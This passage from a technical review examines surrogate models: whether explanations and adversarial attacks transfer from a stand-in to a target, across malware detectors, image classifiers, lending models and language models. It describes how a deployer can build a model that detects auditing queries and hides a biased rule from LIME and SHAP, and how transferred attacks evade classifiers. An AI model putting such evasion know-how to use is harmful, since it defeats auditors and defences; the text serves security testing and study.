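Each list of top features held ten, or 50 for DAMD, whose inputs can have hundreds of thousands of features. In every case, two runs of LIME or SHAP shared fewer than half of their top features on average. If a tester runs LIME once on the surrogate and once on the target and finds an overlap of 0.45, they can't conclude that the models differ, because two runs on the target alone might overlap no more than that.

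Each LIME explanation here used 500 altered copies, and using more would probably make the results steadier. Running extra copies through a surrogate uses no queries to the target, but running even 500 through the target would use up the tester's whole query budget in the lender example.

These tools sometimes return nothing useful. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero. The tools learn from altered copies of an app that change class, and removing features at random rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. Only 31% of the harmless apps in Drebin+ had even 5% of their altered copies change class. The problem is less serious for someone studying evasion, because removing features from a malicious app often does make it look harmless.

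White-box tools such as LRP avoid both problems, and their explanations were also more accurate. To measure accuracy, Warnecke and colleagues removed the features that a tool ranked highest and recorded how far the network's score for its original answer fell. The score falls faster when the explanation is better, so the area under the resulting curve is smaller. On Mimicus+, that area was 0.21 for LRP, 0.26 for LIME and 0.57 for SHAP.

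This gives testers a reason to explain a surrogate even when they could run LIME on the target, since a good explanation of a close copy may be more useful than a poor explanation of the target itself. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that a stolen copy is a good alternative to black-box explanations, but they support this only with the overlap figures. They could have tested it directly by removing the surrogate's top features from the original model's inputs and comparing the fall in score with the fall from removing LIME's top features.

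### A claim that explanations transfer

Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*. They argue that two models trained on similar data will give similar explanations, whatever their architecture, and they call this the transferability of explainability. Their target was a malware classifier made of 100 boosted trees, and their stand-in was a neural network with two hidden layers. The stand-in was trained on labelled files, not on the target's outputs, so it was not a surrogate in the sense used here.

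They used Kendall's tau to compare how the surrogate and the target ranked up to 2,381 features. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A weighted version gives the top features more influence. They then used the surrogate's ranking to choose which features of malicious files to alter, and counted how often the target accepted the altered files. The table gives the figures for SHAP and for a control that ranked the features at random.

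| | Same training files | Separate files | Separate files, partly different features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.682 |
| Weighted rank correlation | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Attack success, SHAP ranking | 37.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% |
| Attack success, random ranking | 36.4% | 11.5% | 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that their attack succeeded 37% of the time, while an earlier attack on the same classifier succeeded less than 25% of the time. They got 37% when both models had the same training files, and a random ranking did nearly as well in that condition, so the explanations can't be the main reason for the improvement.

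With separate training files, the SHAP ranking did three times as well as the random one, which is better evidence that the explanations carried over. But the random ranking's success fell from 36.4% to 11.5%, which is puzzling because a random ranking doesn't use the stand-in, so the stand-in's training files shouldn't affect it. The target also changed, since it had only half as many training files in this condition, but its accuracy dropped by just 0.3 percentage points. The fall in the random ranking's success may be due to chance in which rankings were drawn.

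The rank correlations are also surprisingly high. Leaving ties aside, 0.989 means that a neural network and a set of trees put more than 99% of pairs of features in the same order. Warnecke's surrogates, which were much more like their targets, missed three or more of the top ten features. The measures differ, so the results don't strictly conflict. Three of the four explanation tools that Rosenberg and colleagues used follow gradients or relevance through a neural network, and the researchers don't explain how they applied these tools to the boosted trees. SHAP works on both kinds of model, so its figures are the easiest to interpret.

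### Eleven language models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers can learn about a closed language model by studying an open one. They compared eleven models: four from Meta's Llama family, four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main data set was BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a true-or-false question about it.

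For a prompt $x$, they measured how strongly a model $M$ leans towards "true" by its log-odds:

$$\ell_M(x)=\log P_M(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P_M(\text{false}\mid x).$$

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the change that its removal causes,

$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i)=\ell_M(x)-\ell_M(x\text{ without }i).$$

If a model's log-odds fall from 3 to 1 when a sentence disappears, that sentence had contributed 2 towards "true". For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, the paper defines

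$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T),$$

where $r^2$ is the squared correlation over all prompts, or over all sentences of all prompts. It is 1 when one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. Prediction fidelity in this sense is therefore different from the share of matching answers that "fidelity" means elsewhere in these pages.

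Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Prediction fidelity was higher in every pair. When the surrogate was open and the target was closed or reached only through a hosted service, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40.

Random variation explains little of the shortfall in attribution fidelity. If $\rho_M$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model $M$, attribution fidelity between a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$ can't exceed $\rho_S\rho_T$, and the lowest ceiling for any pair was 0.91. The prompt's layout also doesn't fully explain the agreement between models. Deleting the question, for example, moves most models away from the answer they gave, so two models' attributions can appear to agree even if the models use the passage differently. When Chlenski and colleagues counted only sentences from the passage,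 median attribution fidelity was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when they shuffled one model's attributions among comparable sentences.

### The gap when the correct answer is fixed

The 0.72 and 0.45 aren't on the same scale, so they don't show that models agree on answers more than on reasons. Suppose two models both give log-odds of about +5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with unrelated scatter (a standard deviation of 2). With equal numbers of each, their $r^2$ is $(25/29)^2$, or 0.74, because both models usually answer correctly. Among the "true" prompts alone, $r^2$ is zero. Attributions don't get this boost, because each one is the difference between two log-odds for almost the same prompt, so the ±5 offset cancels.

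Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by splitting the BoolQ prompts:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap narrows or disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only prompts that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers the correlation. But the split shows that much of the 0.72 correlation came from the models agreeing on which answer is correct.

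The attribution figure doesn't have this problem. For a typical pair, one model's sentence attributions account for less than half of the variance in the other's. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing between surrogates, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity also tended to have higher attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The other data sets gave similar results. The task in ANLI is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and the task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two options fills a blank. RACE is a reading exam with four choices per question.

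| Test | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| WinoGrande | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| RACE | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The ANLI and RACE figures use a related statistic for more than two answers, so they can't be compared directly with the others. They are also less certain because the hosted services returned only the 19 most likely tokens. On ANLI, this left out 14% to 51% of the scores for the possible answers, depending on the model, and Chlenski and colleagues had to fill these in with a low value. They report results split by correct answer only for BoolQ, so it isn't clear how much of the gap on the other tests would remain after the same split.

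The fall to 0.17 for single words matters to anyone who uses a surrogate to decide which word of a prompt to change. Noise doesn't explain the fall, because it was just as large between open models, which gave identical results on every run.

### What looking inside the surrogate adds

Some of what white-box access to a surrogate reveals can mislead. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input, across the open models. Attention patterns were very similar, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variance in another model's attributions. A tester who found the same attention pattern in five open models might reasonably expect the target to share it, but would still know almost nothing about which way each sentence pushes the target's answer.

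The surrogate's most influential sentence was more likely to match the target's when the surrogate's answer depended strongly on a single sentence. The paper calls this dependence support, and a tester can calculate it without querying the target. On the third of BoolQ prompts where Qwen 2.5-14B had the most support, its most influential passage sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. Some of this success was easy to achieve, since on the high-support prompts, choosing a sentence at random would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the one with the most words in common with the question would have been right 63% of the time. The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not help predict when the two models would have the same most influential sentence.

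Qwen's explanations were weakest for errors it didn't share with the target, which are the ones an attacker would most want explained. Among the high-support prompts that a hosted target got wrong, when Qwen made the same mistake it found the target's top sentence 66% to 80% of the time, but when Qwen answered correctly it did so only 40% to 49% of the time.

Chlenski and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with a fixed set of answers, but most uses of language models involve open-ended text. Deleting a sentence can also make the prompt unnatural, which can itself affect the model's output. The researchers left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because those services don't provide log-probabilities, so the method can't currently measure attribution fidelity for some of the targets that outsiders most want to study.

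### Does learning from the target's answers help?

None of the eleven models was trained on another's answers for the experiment. The results therefore apply directly to someone who downloads an open model and uses it as a stand-in for a closed one. Explanations from a copy trained on the target's answers may carry over better, but the experiment didn't test this.

Research on distillation gives some reason to expect a surrogate's explanations to hold for its target. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared two image classifiers, one distilled from a teacher network and one trained independently. Heat maps of the regions that drove each prediction showed that the distilled network relied on regions more like the teacher's than the independent network did. This held for all three distillation methods tested, though to varying degrees. In *Robust Surrogate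 Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the surrogate reportedly preserved the original's predictions and explanations. Both models were graph networks of the same type, and an outsider copying an unknown model can't count on matching its type.

Distillation doesn't automatically preserve explanations. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) measured how far attribution maps shifted between teacher and student, and reduced the shift by adding a training term that rewards matching maps. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) also trains the student on the teacher's explanations, and finds that this makes the student and teacher agree on more answers, especially when data are scarce. Both methods require the target's explanations, so the model's owner can use them, as can a customer of a service that returns explanations, but a copier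 who has only answers can't.

An obvious next experiment is to measure an open model's attribution fidelity, train the model on the target's answers, and measure again. Until someone does this, the closest available estimates for a trained copy are Warnecke's overlaps of 0.55 and 0.7, which come from two small malware detectors.

### Explaining a single decision

When a tester runs LIME on a surrogate, the surrogate approximates the target, and LIME approximates the surrogate with a simple model fitted around one input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) examines the error that LIME's local approximation adds.

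Burger trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and chose 50 points near its decision boundary. Burger then drew random points around each one and fitted a simple logistic model to the network's answers. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the random points fell that close, so they had little influence on the overall mean. The simple model's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average at the 50 points themselves.

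To judge the size of such errors, Burger uses a skill score that, like $R^2$, compares the local model with always guessing the target's average output. The average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 near the point. An applicant who has only just been refused a loan is in this position, close to the boundary, and their explanation would also be the most useful to an attacker.

The size of the neighbourhood can even change the direction of an explanation. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted local models to a similar network within circles of different sizes. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. A lender using such explanations could therefore tell an applicant to raise or lower the same number, depending on the size of the neighbourhood.

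Good fidelity doesn't show which features matter to the target either. In another of Burger's experiments, the target was a random forest trained on the Adult data set. Burger fitted local models to the same records with some or all of the columns shuffled, which breaks the relationships between features. The models' errors on real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the top-ranked feature changed for 16% to 20% of the people. Just drawing a fresh sample from the same neighbourhood changed it for 8%.

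A simple surrogate can also miss the most valuable part of what the target has learned. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. But the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87 against the true costs, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on the data and 0.67 for the surrogate. Whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model was in the 8% of variance that the surrogate didn't explain, so a competitor who read the surrogate's coefficients would learn only the network's general trends.

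### Models built to fool explanation tools

In the experiments so far, nobody was trying to hide anything. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to deploy a biased model and knows that a regulator will examine it with explanation tools. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered records, and many of these look unlike real ones. The company can therefore train a detector to tell them apart and build a model that switches between two rules:

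$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from $f$, while the explanation tool mostly gets outputs from $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants, community crime rates, and German loan applicants. In the defendants' data, $f$ predicted reoffending from race alone. The detector was an ordinary random forest trained on real and altered records. LIME and SHAP had identified the biased rule when they explained $f$ directly, but their explanations of the combined model made it look innocuous. A later paper, *SHLIME* (2025), proposes a variant of the tools intended to resist this trick.

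A surrogate can help an auditor here if it is trained on real records. As long as the detector works, the model applies the biased rule to every real record, so a decision tree fitted to a log of actual decisions would split on race. A surrogate trained on made-up applicants could learn the harmless rule instead.

An honest owner could cause the same problem by accident. A service that follows Hall's recommendation to reject random-looking inputs will respond differently to a tester's artificial queries than to its customers' queries. These artificial queries can be very unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features from the Adult data, 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't help.

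### Checking an explanation against the target

Hall and colleagues checked a surrogate against the target's partial dependence curves, but an outsider usually has too few queries to do this. The sentence-deletion test needs fewer queries and works for other kinds of model. The tester gives both models the same inputs, makes the same small changes to them, and compares how much each model's output changes.

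Suppose the lender's model uses ten features and returns a probability, and the tester has 500 queries. Testing every feature of one application takes 11 queries, one for the original and one for each altered version, so 40 applications take 440. This gives 400 changes in the target's log-odds to compare with the surrogate's 400. If the two sets are closely correlated, the surrogate's attributions are a reasonable guide to the target, at least for applications and changes of that kind. The tester can use the remaining 60 queries to repeat some of the tests and see how much the target's answers vary when the input stays the same.

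The tester should replace each value with one from a similar real application instead of zero, because a zero might trigger an input check or describe an applicant who couldn't exist. To compare the results with chance, the tester should also shuffle the surrogate's changes among the applications, separately for each feature. The correlation that remains after shuffling comes from general facts, such as that debts usually matter more than address history. Any correlation above that level is evidence that the surrogate can predict which applications a feature matters for.

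If the service returns only "approved" or "declined", most single changes will have no visible effect. The tester can instead choose applications that the surrogate places close to the boundary and change the surrogate's three highest-ranked features together. Changing three low-ranked features in the same applications provides the control. Submitting 150 applications in their original form and with each set of changes takes 450 queries. If the target's decision changes in 60 cases with the high-ranked features and 10 with the low-ranked ones, at least some of the high-ranked features affect the target's decisions, although the test doesn't show which of the three was responsible.

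Other checks need no queries to the target, so they should come first. The tester can rerun LIME or SHAP on the surrogate with different random samples, as Poyiadzi and colleagues did with 500 refits for each neighbourhood size, and discard any feature whose rank or sign keeps changing. For a local explanation, the tester can also measure Burger's skill score close to the application in question. If a feature fails these checks, the explanation of its effect is unreliable even for the surrogate, so there is no point in using queries to test it on the target.

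## Experiments on whether attacks planned on a surrogate work on the target

An attacker doesn't need a correct explanation of the target if inputs planned on a surrogate still fool the target. In the lender example, the surrogate tree predicted that 98% of the altered applications would succeed, and 75% did. Researchers have measured how often such attacks transfer, mostly between image classifiers they controlled themselves, and they have a partial theory of when transfer happens.

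Most of these experiments use adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model. They start from an input $x$ that the model gets right and look for an input $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that it gets wrong. For photographs, the limit keeps the change too small for a person to notice. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that in malware detection, the size of the change may not matter as long as the malicious program still works.

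An adversarial example found on one model often fools another. Both have learned the same task, so a change that pushes one towards a wrong answer tends to push the other the same way.

### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this idea into a formula. A model's loss is a number that rises as its output gets further from the correct answer. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's. The gradient $\nabla\hat\ell$ gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the surrogate's loss fastest, so an attacker who has only the surrogate moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction. The target's loss then rises by approximately

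$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\, S\, R,\qquad S=\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert,\qquad R=\frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert}.$$

$S$ is the target's sensitivity to small changes, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An attack planned directly on the target would have $R=1$, so $R$ is also the share of a direct attack's effect that an attack planned on the surrogate achieves.

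Suppose a lender scores applicants on income $i$ and savings $s$, both measured relative to the average, and approves anyone whose score $3i+4s$ is above zero. An applicant with a score of −4 can misstate the two figures by a total distance of 1. The table shows the results of planning this change on different surrogates.

| Surrogate's score | Alignment | Rise in the target's score | Target's answer |
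|---|---|---|---|
| $3i+4s$ (a perfect copy) | 1 | 5 | approve |
| $4i+3s$ | 0.96 | 4.8 | approve |
| $i$ | 0.6 | 3 | decline |
| $4i-3s$ | 0 | 0 | decline |

The last surrogate is useless for this attack, but it could still have perfect fidelity. If income and savings were equal in every record of the log, both scores would have the same sign as $i$, so the two models would agree on every record, as with the lender's two income figures.

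The formula assumes the loss is roughly linear near the input. But a flexible model's loss can have many local maxima, and an attacker trying to increase the loss may stop at one that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They estimate it by retraining the surrogate on fresh samples of data and measuring how much its loss at the same point varies. If the local maxima move with each sample, the target probably doesn't share them.

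They tested the account on pictures of handwritten eights and nines, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. They used six kinds of model, each in a flexible and a more constrained version. Within each kind, the constrained targets were harder to fool, and the constrained surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did nearly as well. Alignment also predicted how much of a direct attack's effect a transferred attack would have. The main findings held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a malicious app.

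Random forests don't fit a simple ranking of models by safety, because their robustness depended on the data. They were easy to fool on the digits because some trees split on tiny differences. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features and so seldom affected enough trees to change the prediction.

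Like the malware stand-in of Rosenberg and colleagues, these surrogates were trained on labelled data, not on the target's answers. So were those in the other transfer experiments in this section, which makes "stand-in" the better word for them all. The experiments show what an attacker can do without querying the target. A surrogate trained on the target's answers may well be better aligned with the target, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

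Measuring alignment directly requires the target's gradients, so an outsider can't do it, but the owner of a neural network can compute it for any surrogate in moments, without running an attack. This makes alignment a useful addition to fidelity in a white-hat exercise, since fidelity alone wouldn't have exposed the last surrogate in the table.

### What an attacker gains by knowing about a defence

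Developers can make an image classifier harder to fool through adversarial or robust training, which means training it on adversarial examples. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether an owner should reveal that a model has this defence. They ran nine published attacks on 181 models, some defended and some not, using photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

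The attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks planned on undefended surrogates raised the error of undefended targets by 71 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for attacks planned on a typical defended surrogate. Against defended targets, attacks planned on undefended surrogates raised error by 2.5 points, while those planned on the defended surrogate raised it by 9.

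The choice of stand-in can therefore change the conclusion of a security test. The most effective attack on the defended CIFAR-10 models added 4.6 points of error when planned on undefended stand-ins and 17.2 points when planned on a defended one. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended stand-ins, severely underestimated the danger to defended models.

They then used game theory to compare an owner who announces the choice of model with one who keeps it secret. In one of the attacks on ImageNet, if the owner announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended stand-in and the target's error is 36.41%. An owner who secretly deployed an undefended model about a fifth of the time could hold the expected error to 36.07%, because the attacker would sometimes pick the wrong stand-in. Announcing the choice raised the expected error in 11 of 18 combinations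 of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. It can, but the conflict is tiny when the only fact disclosed is that the model has a defence. Defending a model is nearly always the better choice for its owner, so an attacker can guess that there is a defence without being told. Any attacker who thinks of trying a defended surrogate can close most of the gap between 4.6 and 17.2 points.

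### Do robust stand-ins make better attacks?

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image networks to resist attacks and compared them with standard versions of the same designs. They found that attacks planned on the robust surrogates transferred better to both robust and standard targets. If so, a developer who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other developers' models.

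The two studies' findings agree for robust targets but differ for standard ones. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on ImageNet under attack. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Target | Stand-in | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Standard | Robust | 67.6% | 26.6% |
| Robust | Standard | 70.0% | 48.1% |
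| Robust | Robust | 67.4% | 13.2% |

Their set-ups differ in at least three ways. Awad and colleagues used one attack, chosen because it transfers well between different network designs, while Fenaux and colleagues averaged over nine, including some weak ones. The attacks in *Defense That Attacks* could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, four times the limit Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. The robust training was light, preparing the networks for changes of only 2 steps.

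Light training partly explains the 13.2% figure. One of the robust networks, DenseNet121, classified 63.5% of unaltered images correctly, but a direct attack limited to 5 steps reduced this to 8.1%. A network like this has little protection against changes of 16 steps, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

The strength of the robust training may also explain why the two studies disagree about standard targets. According to Demontis and colleagues, attacks should transfer better from a surrogate with a smoother loss. A little robust training might smooth the loss while leaving the network fairly similar to a standard one. Heavier training might change what the network relies on so much that its gradients no longer align with a standard target's. But the larger changes to the inputs or the choice of attack could be responsible instead. Neither study varied the strength of the training and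 the size of the changes separately, which would settle the question.

Awad and colleagues base their own explanation on integrated gradients, a white-box tool that adds up a network's gradients as an image brightens from black to its normal appearance. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust network's attributions fell on the head, body and legs, while a standard network's fell on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that different networks are more likely to share features like the head and body, so an attack on those features should work on more networks. This is plausible, but it is based on example images, and they didn't test whether these attributions predict transfer.

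Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust stand-ins. They took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the weakest to the strongest, and used each to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the stand-in's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that the stand-in's degree of robustness matters little. With only ten stand-ins, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, but the experiment could also miss a real effect of moderate size.

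### Predicting transfer in advance

An owner would save a lot of work if a quick comparison of two models could show whether attacks will transfer between them. Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to build such a comparison in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. Image networks turn each picture into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, before they produce an answer. Dale and colleagues fed the same pictures to a surrogate and a target, plotted the surrogate's feature vectors on a two-dimensional map, and placed the target's vectors on the same map. They then measured how far apart the two sets of points were, from 0 for complete overlap to 1. Most deployed services don't return feature vectors, so an outsider could seldom use the method as it stands.

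They compared this distance with the target's accuracy under a simple gradient attack, for pairs drawn from five networks, on three data sets. The correlation was −0.56. They report that similar features go with successful transfer, but the negative correlation implies the opposite. Accuracy under attack was higher when the features were more similar, and the paper defines lower accuracy as a more successful attack, though its main graph labels high accuracy as success.

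The correlation also comes almost entirely from differences between the data sets. In the paper's figures for each pair of networks, the correlation within a single data set is −0.14 for pictures of clothing, 0.04 for aerial photographs and 0.39 for synthetic scenes. The last has the sign that the hypothesis predicts, but it is based on 17 pairs and could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that this distance predicts transfer.

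In the same list, for the clothing pictures, an attack planned on the ResNet network left the MobileNet network with 79% accuracy, while an attack planned on MobileNet left ResNet with 25%. A symmetric measure of similarity can't predict both results. The formula of Demontis and colleagues allows for the difference because it includes the target's sensitivity, which differs between the two directions, as well as alignment, which is the same in both.

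### What a failed attack shows

If an attack planned on a surrogate works on the target, the target has a weakness, however poor the surrogate was. A failure is harder to interpret, because the target may resist the attack, the surrogate may be badly aligned with the target, or the tester may have searched badly. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how the tester applied them.

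Statistics can't remove the ambiguity. Suppose an owner plans 300 alterations on one surrogate and the target resists them all. The formula for perfect agreement in the section on theory then puts that attack's success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to attacks planned on a different surrogate. The defended CIFAR-10 models, for example, would have looked fairly safe to a tester who tried only undefended surrogates.

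A few checks can show whether an attack failed because of a poor search. The attack should work on the surrogate, and allowing larger changes to the input should never make it less successful. With no limit on the changes, it should always succeed, because it can turn the input into a genuine member of the other class. Testers should also push their examples well past the surrogate's decision boundary, because examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than those it only narrowly misclassifies.

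The owner of a neural network can also find out whether an attack failed because of the surrogate. If the target's sensitivity $S$ is large and the alignment $R$ is small, the target is vulnerable and a better surrogate would probably have shown it. If $S$ is small, the target may be robust, or it may have a defence that makes its gradients useless without making it harder to fool. For example, rounding every input before it reaches the model makes the exact gradient zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to follow, although a slightly larger step might still change the answer.

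### The case for attacking the target directly

Researchers call such gradients obfuscated or masked, and they have misled many developers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. It defeated seven of them by adapting its attacks to get around the unhelpful gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designed separate attacks for thirteen more published defences to check whether their developers had tested them adequately.

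This history is the main reason for testing with full knowledge of the target. A tester with that knowledge can do whatever an outsider can, so in principle a model that resists every white-box attack also resists every attack through a surrogate. Carlini and colleagues stress that the reverse doesn't follow. They also invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A model's parameters are hard to replace, because that means retraining, and the extraction attacks described earlier recover them from queries.

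Direct attacks can also find rare failures that random inputs miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a deliberate search might find the failure directly.

Even so, they recommend attacks through a substitute model as an extra check. A white-box attack is stronger only if the tester carries it out well, and it can fail when the defence masks the target's gradients. A substitute without the defence has usable gradients, so an attack planned on it can succeed where the direct one failed. Similarly, when Demontis and colleagues corrupted training data instead of inputs, attacks planned on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than attacks planned on the target itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the search find a better solution.

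### The case for imitating real attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers have concentrated on the wrong attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

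In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the query counts alone don't reflect the time the winners spent.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that testers should estimate what an attack costs, including human effort, and concentrate on attacks an adversary would pay for. They also argue for testing the whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated querying, and results are delayed, so an attacker gets little feedback. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat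 Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) uses a cost model to argue that adversarial attacks are unlikely in most businesses.

On this view, a surrogate exercise with a realistic budget is better than a white-box test, because an owner who spends a year fixing weaknesses that only an insider could find may leave the model open to simple attacks. A defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is also worth having, since most attackers are poorly informed.

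The evidence about real attackers is weaker than the title suggests, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove its claim. Criminals don't publish their methods, and a victim who sees an altered input usually can't tell how the attacker found it. The sample also included only phishing pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently labeled "legitimate". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that nobody has shown a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search.

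The argument may not depend on gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow the same strategy without computing a gradient, by trying random changes and keeping the best. This would exploit the same weakness in the target. Attackers probably also need less expertise than they did in 2022, because they can now ask an AI system to write the code.

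### What both tests would tell an owner

The two camps are partly answering different questions. One asks whether a weakness exists, and the other asks whether anyone is likely to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that testing a spam filter whose attackers lack access to the model should differ from testing a self-driving car for the worst case.

Suppose a lender uses a neural network and takes 200 declined applications. Its tester may alter only facts that an applicant could misstate, and only by plausible amounts. With full access to the network, the tester finds an alteration that wins approval for 160 of them. A second tester, who has a surrogate trained on 500 queries, plans one alteration for each application, and 60 succeed. (These figures are invented.)

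The lender would estimate that 30% of applications are vulnerable from the surrogate test alone and 80% from the direct test alone, but the direct test wouldn't show how many of those a stranger could exploit. It learns more by comparing the two results for each application, as Carlini and colleagues advise. If the direct attack failed on 12 of the 60 applications where the surrogate attack succeeded, then at least 172 of the 200, or 86%, are vulnerable. The direct attack would also need improving, perhaps because masked gradients made it miss those 12.

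The weaknesses behind the 60 successes need fixing first, because someone with 500 queries could already exploit them. The direct attack also found 112 weaknesses that the surrogate attack missed. Their urgency depends on how likely the network's parameters are to leak and whether a stranger could build a better surrogate. The lender can investigate whether a better surrogate is possible by repeating the test with 5,000 queries or several kinds of surrogate.

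As a further comparison, suggested by Apruzzese and colleagues' contest, the lender could ask an experienced loan broker to alter the same 200 applications by judgement alone, without a surrogate. If the broker gets 70 approved, an attacker has little reason to train a model, and the lender should first fix whatever the broker exploited. If the broker gets only five approved, the surrogate gives a stranger a real advantage, and limiting queries would be worthwhile.

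## Experiments on what can be learned about the training data

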